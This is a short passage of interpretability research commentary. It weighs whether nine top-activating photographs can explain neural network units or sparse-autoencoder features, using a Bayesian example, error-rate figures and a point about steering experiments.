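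How much this argument shows depends on what else could explain the failures. Suppose a researcher initially sees a 50% chance that top photographs are a good way to explain something with a single meaning and, independently, a 50% chance that the units in a study each have a single meaning. People will succeed only if both are true, which has a probability of 25%.

If people fail, three equally likely possibilities remain, and top photographs are a good method in only one of them. The researcher's confidence in the method should therefore fall from 50% to 33%, and the researcher should also be less confident that people will do well on features explained in the same way. But if the researcher already knew that the units were mixed, people would have been certain to fail however good the method was, so confidence in it should stay at 50%.

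So the disagreement is largely about how much of people's difficulty comes from mixing. The experiments in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* give a rough estimate. Switching from units to learned directions reduced errors from 21% to 17% in the first experiment, 24% to 15% in the second, and 23% to 19% in the third, which is between roughly a fifth and a little over a third of the errors.

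Some of the remaining errors must be due to inattention, and some to directions that still mix several features, since the factorization is unlikely to have found perfect ones. But many could also have occurred because nine photographs are often a poor explanation, whatever they are meant to explain. This supports extending the null results beyond single units, at least as a criticism of the explanations.

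If top-activating photographs don't help people predict activations, that is a weaker criticism of features themselves. A feature may have a single meaning that nine photographs don't convey, and a written description, examples from the whole activation range, or evidence of the feature's effects might convey it better. The null result would then be a reason to change the explanation and test people again.

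Good scores with top photographs wouldn't settle the matter either. As *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, a vision feature's top images can clearly belong together even when the feature has no effect on what the model does. Steering experiments with SAE latents have found a similar gap between what activates a latent and what the latent can change. Success with photographs would only show that the feature was a sensible one to try, and the researchers would still have to intervene on it.
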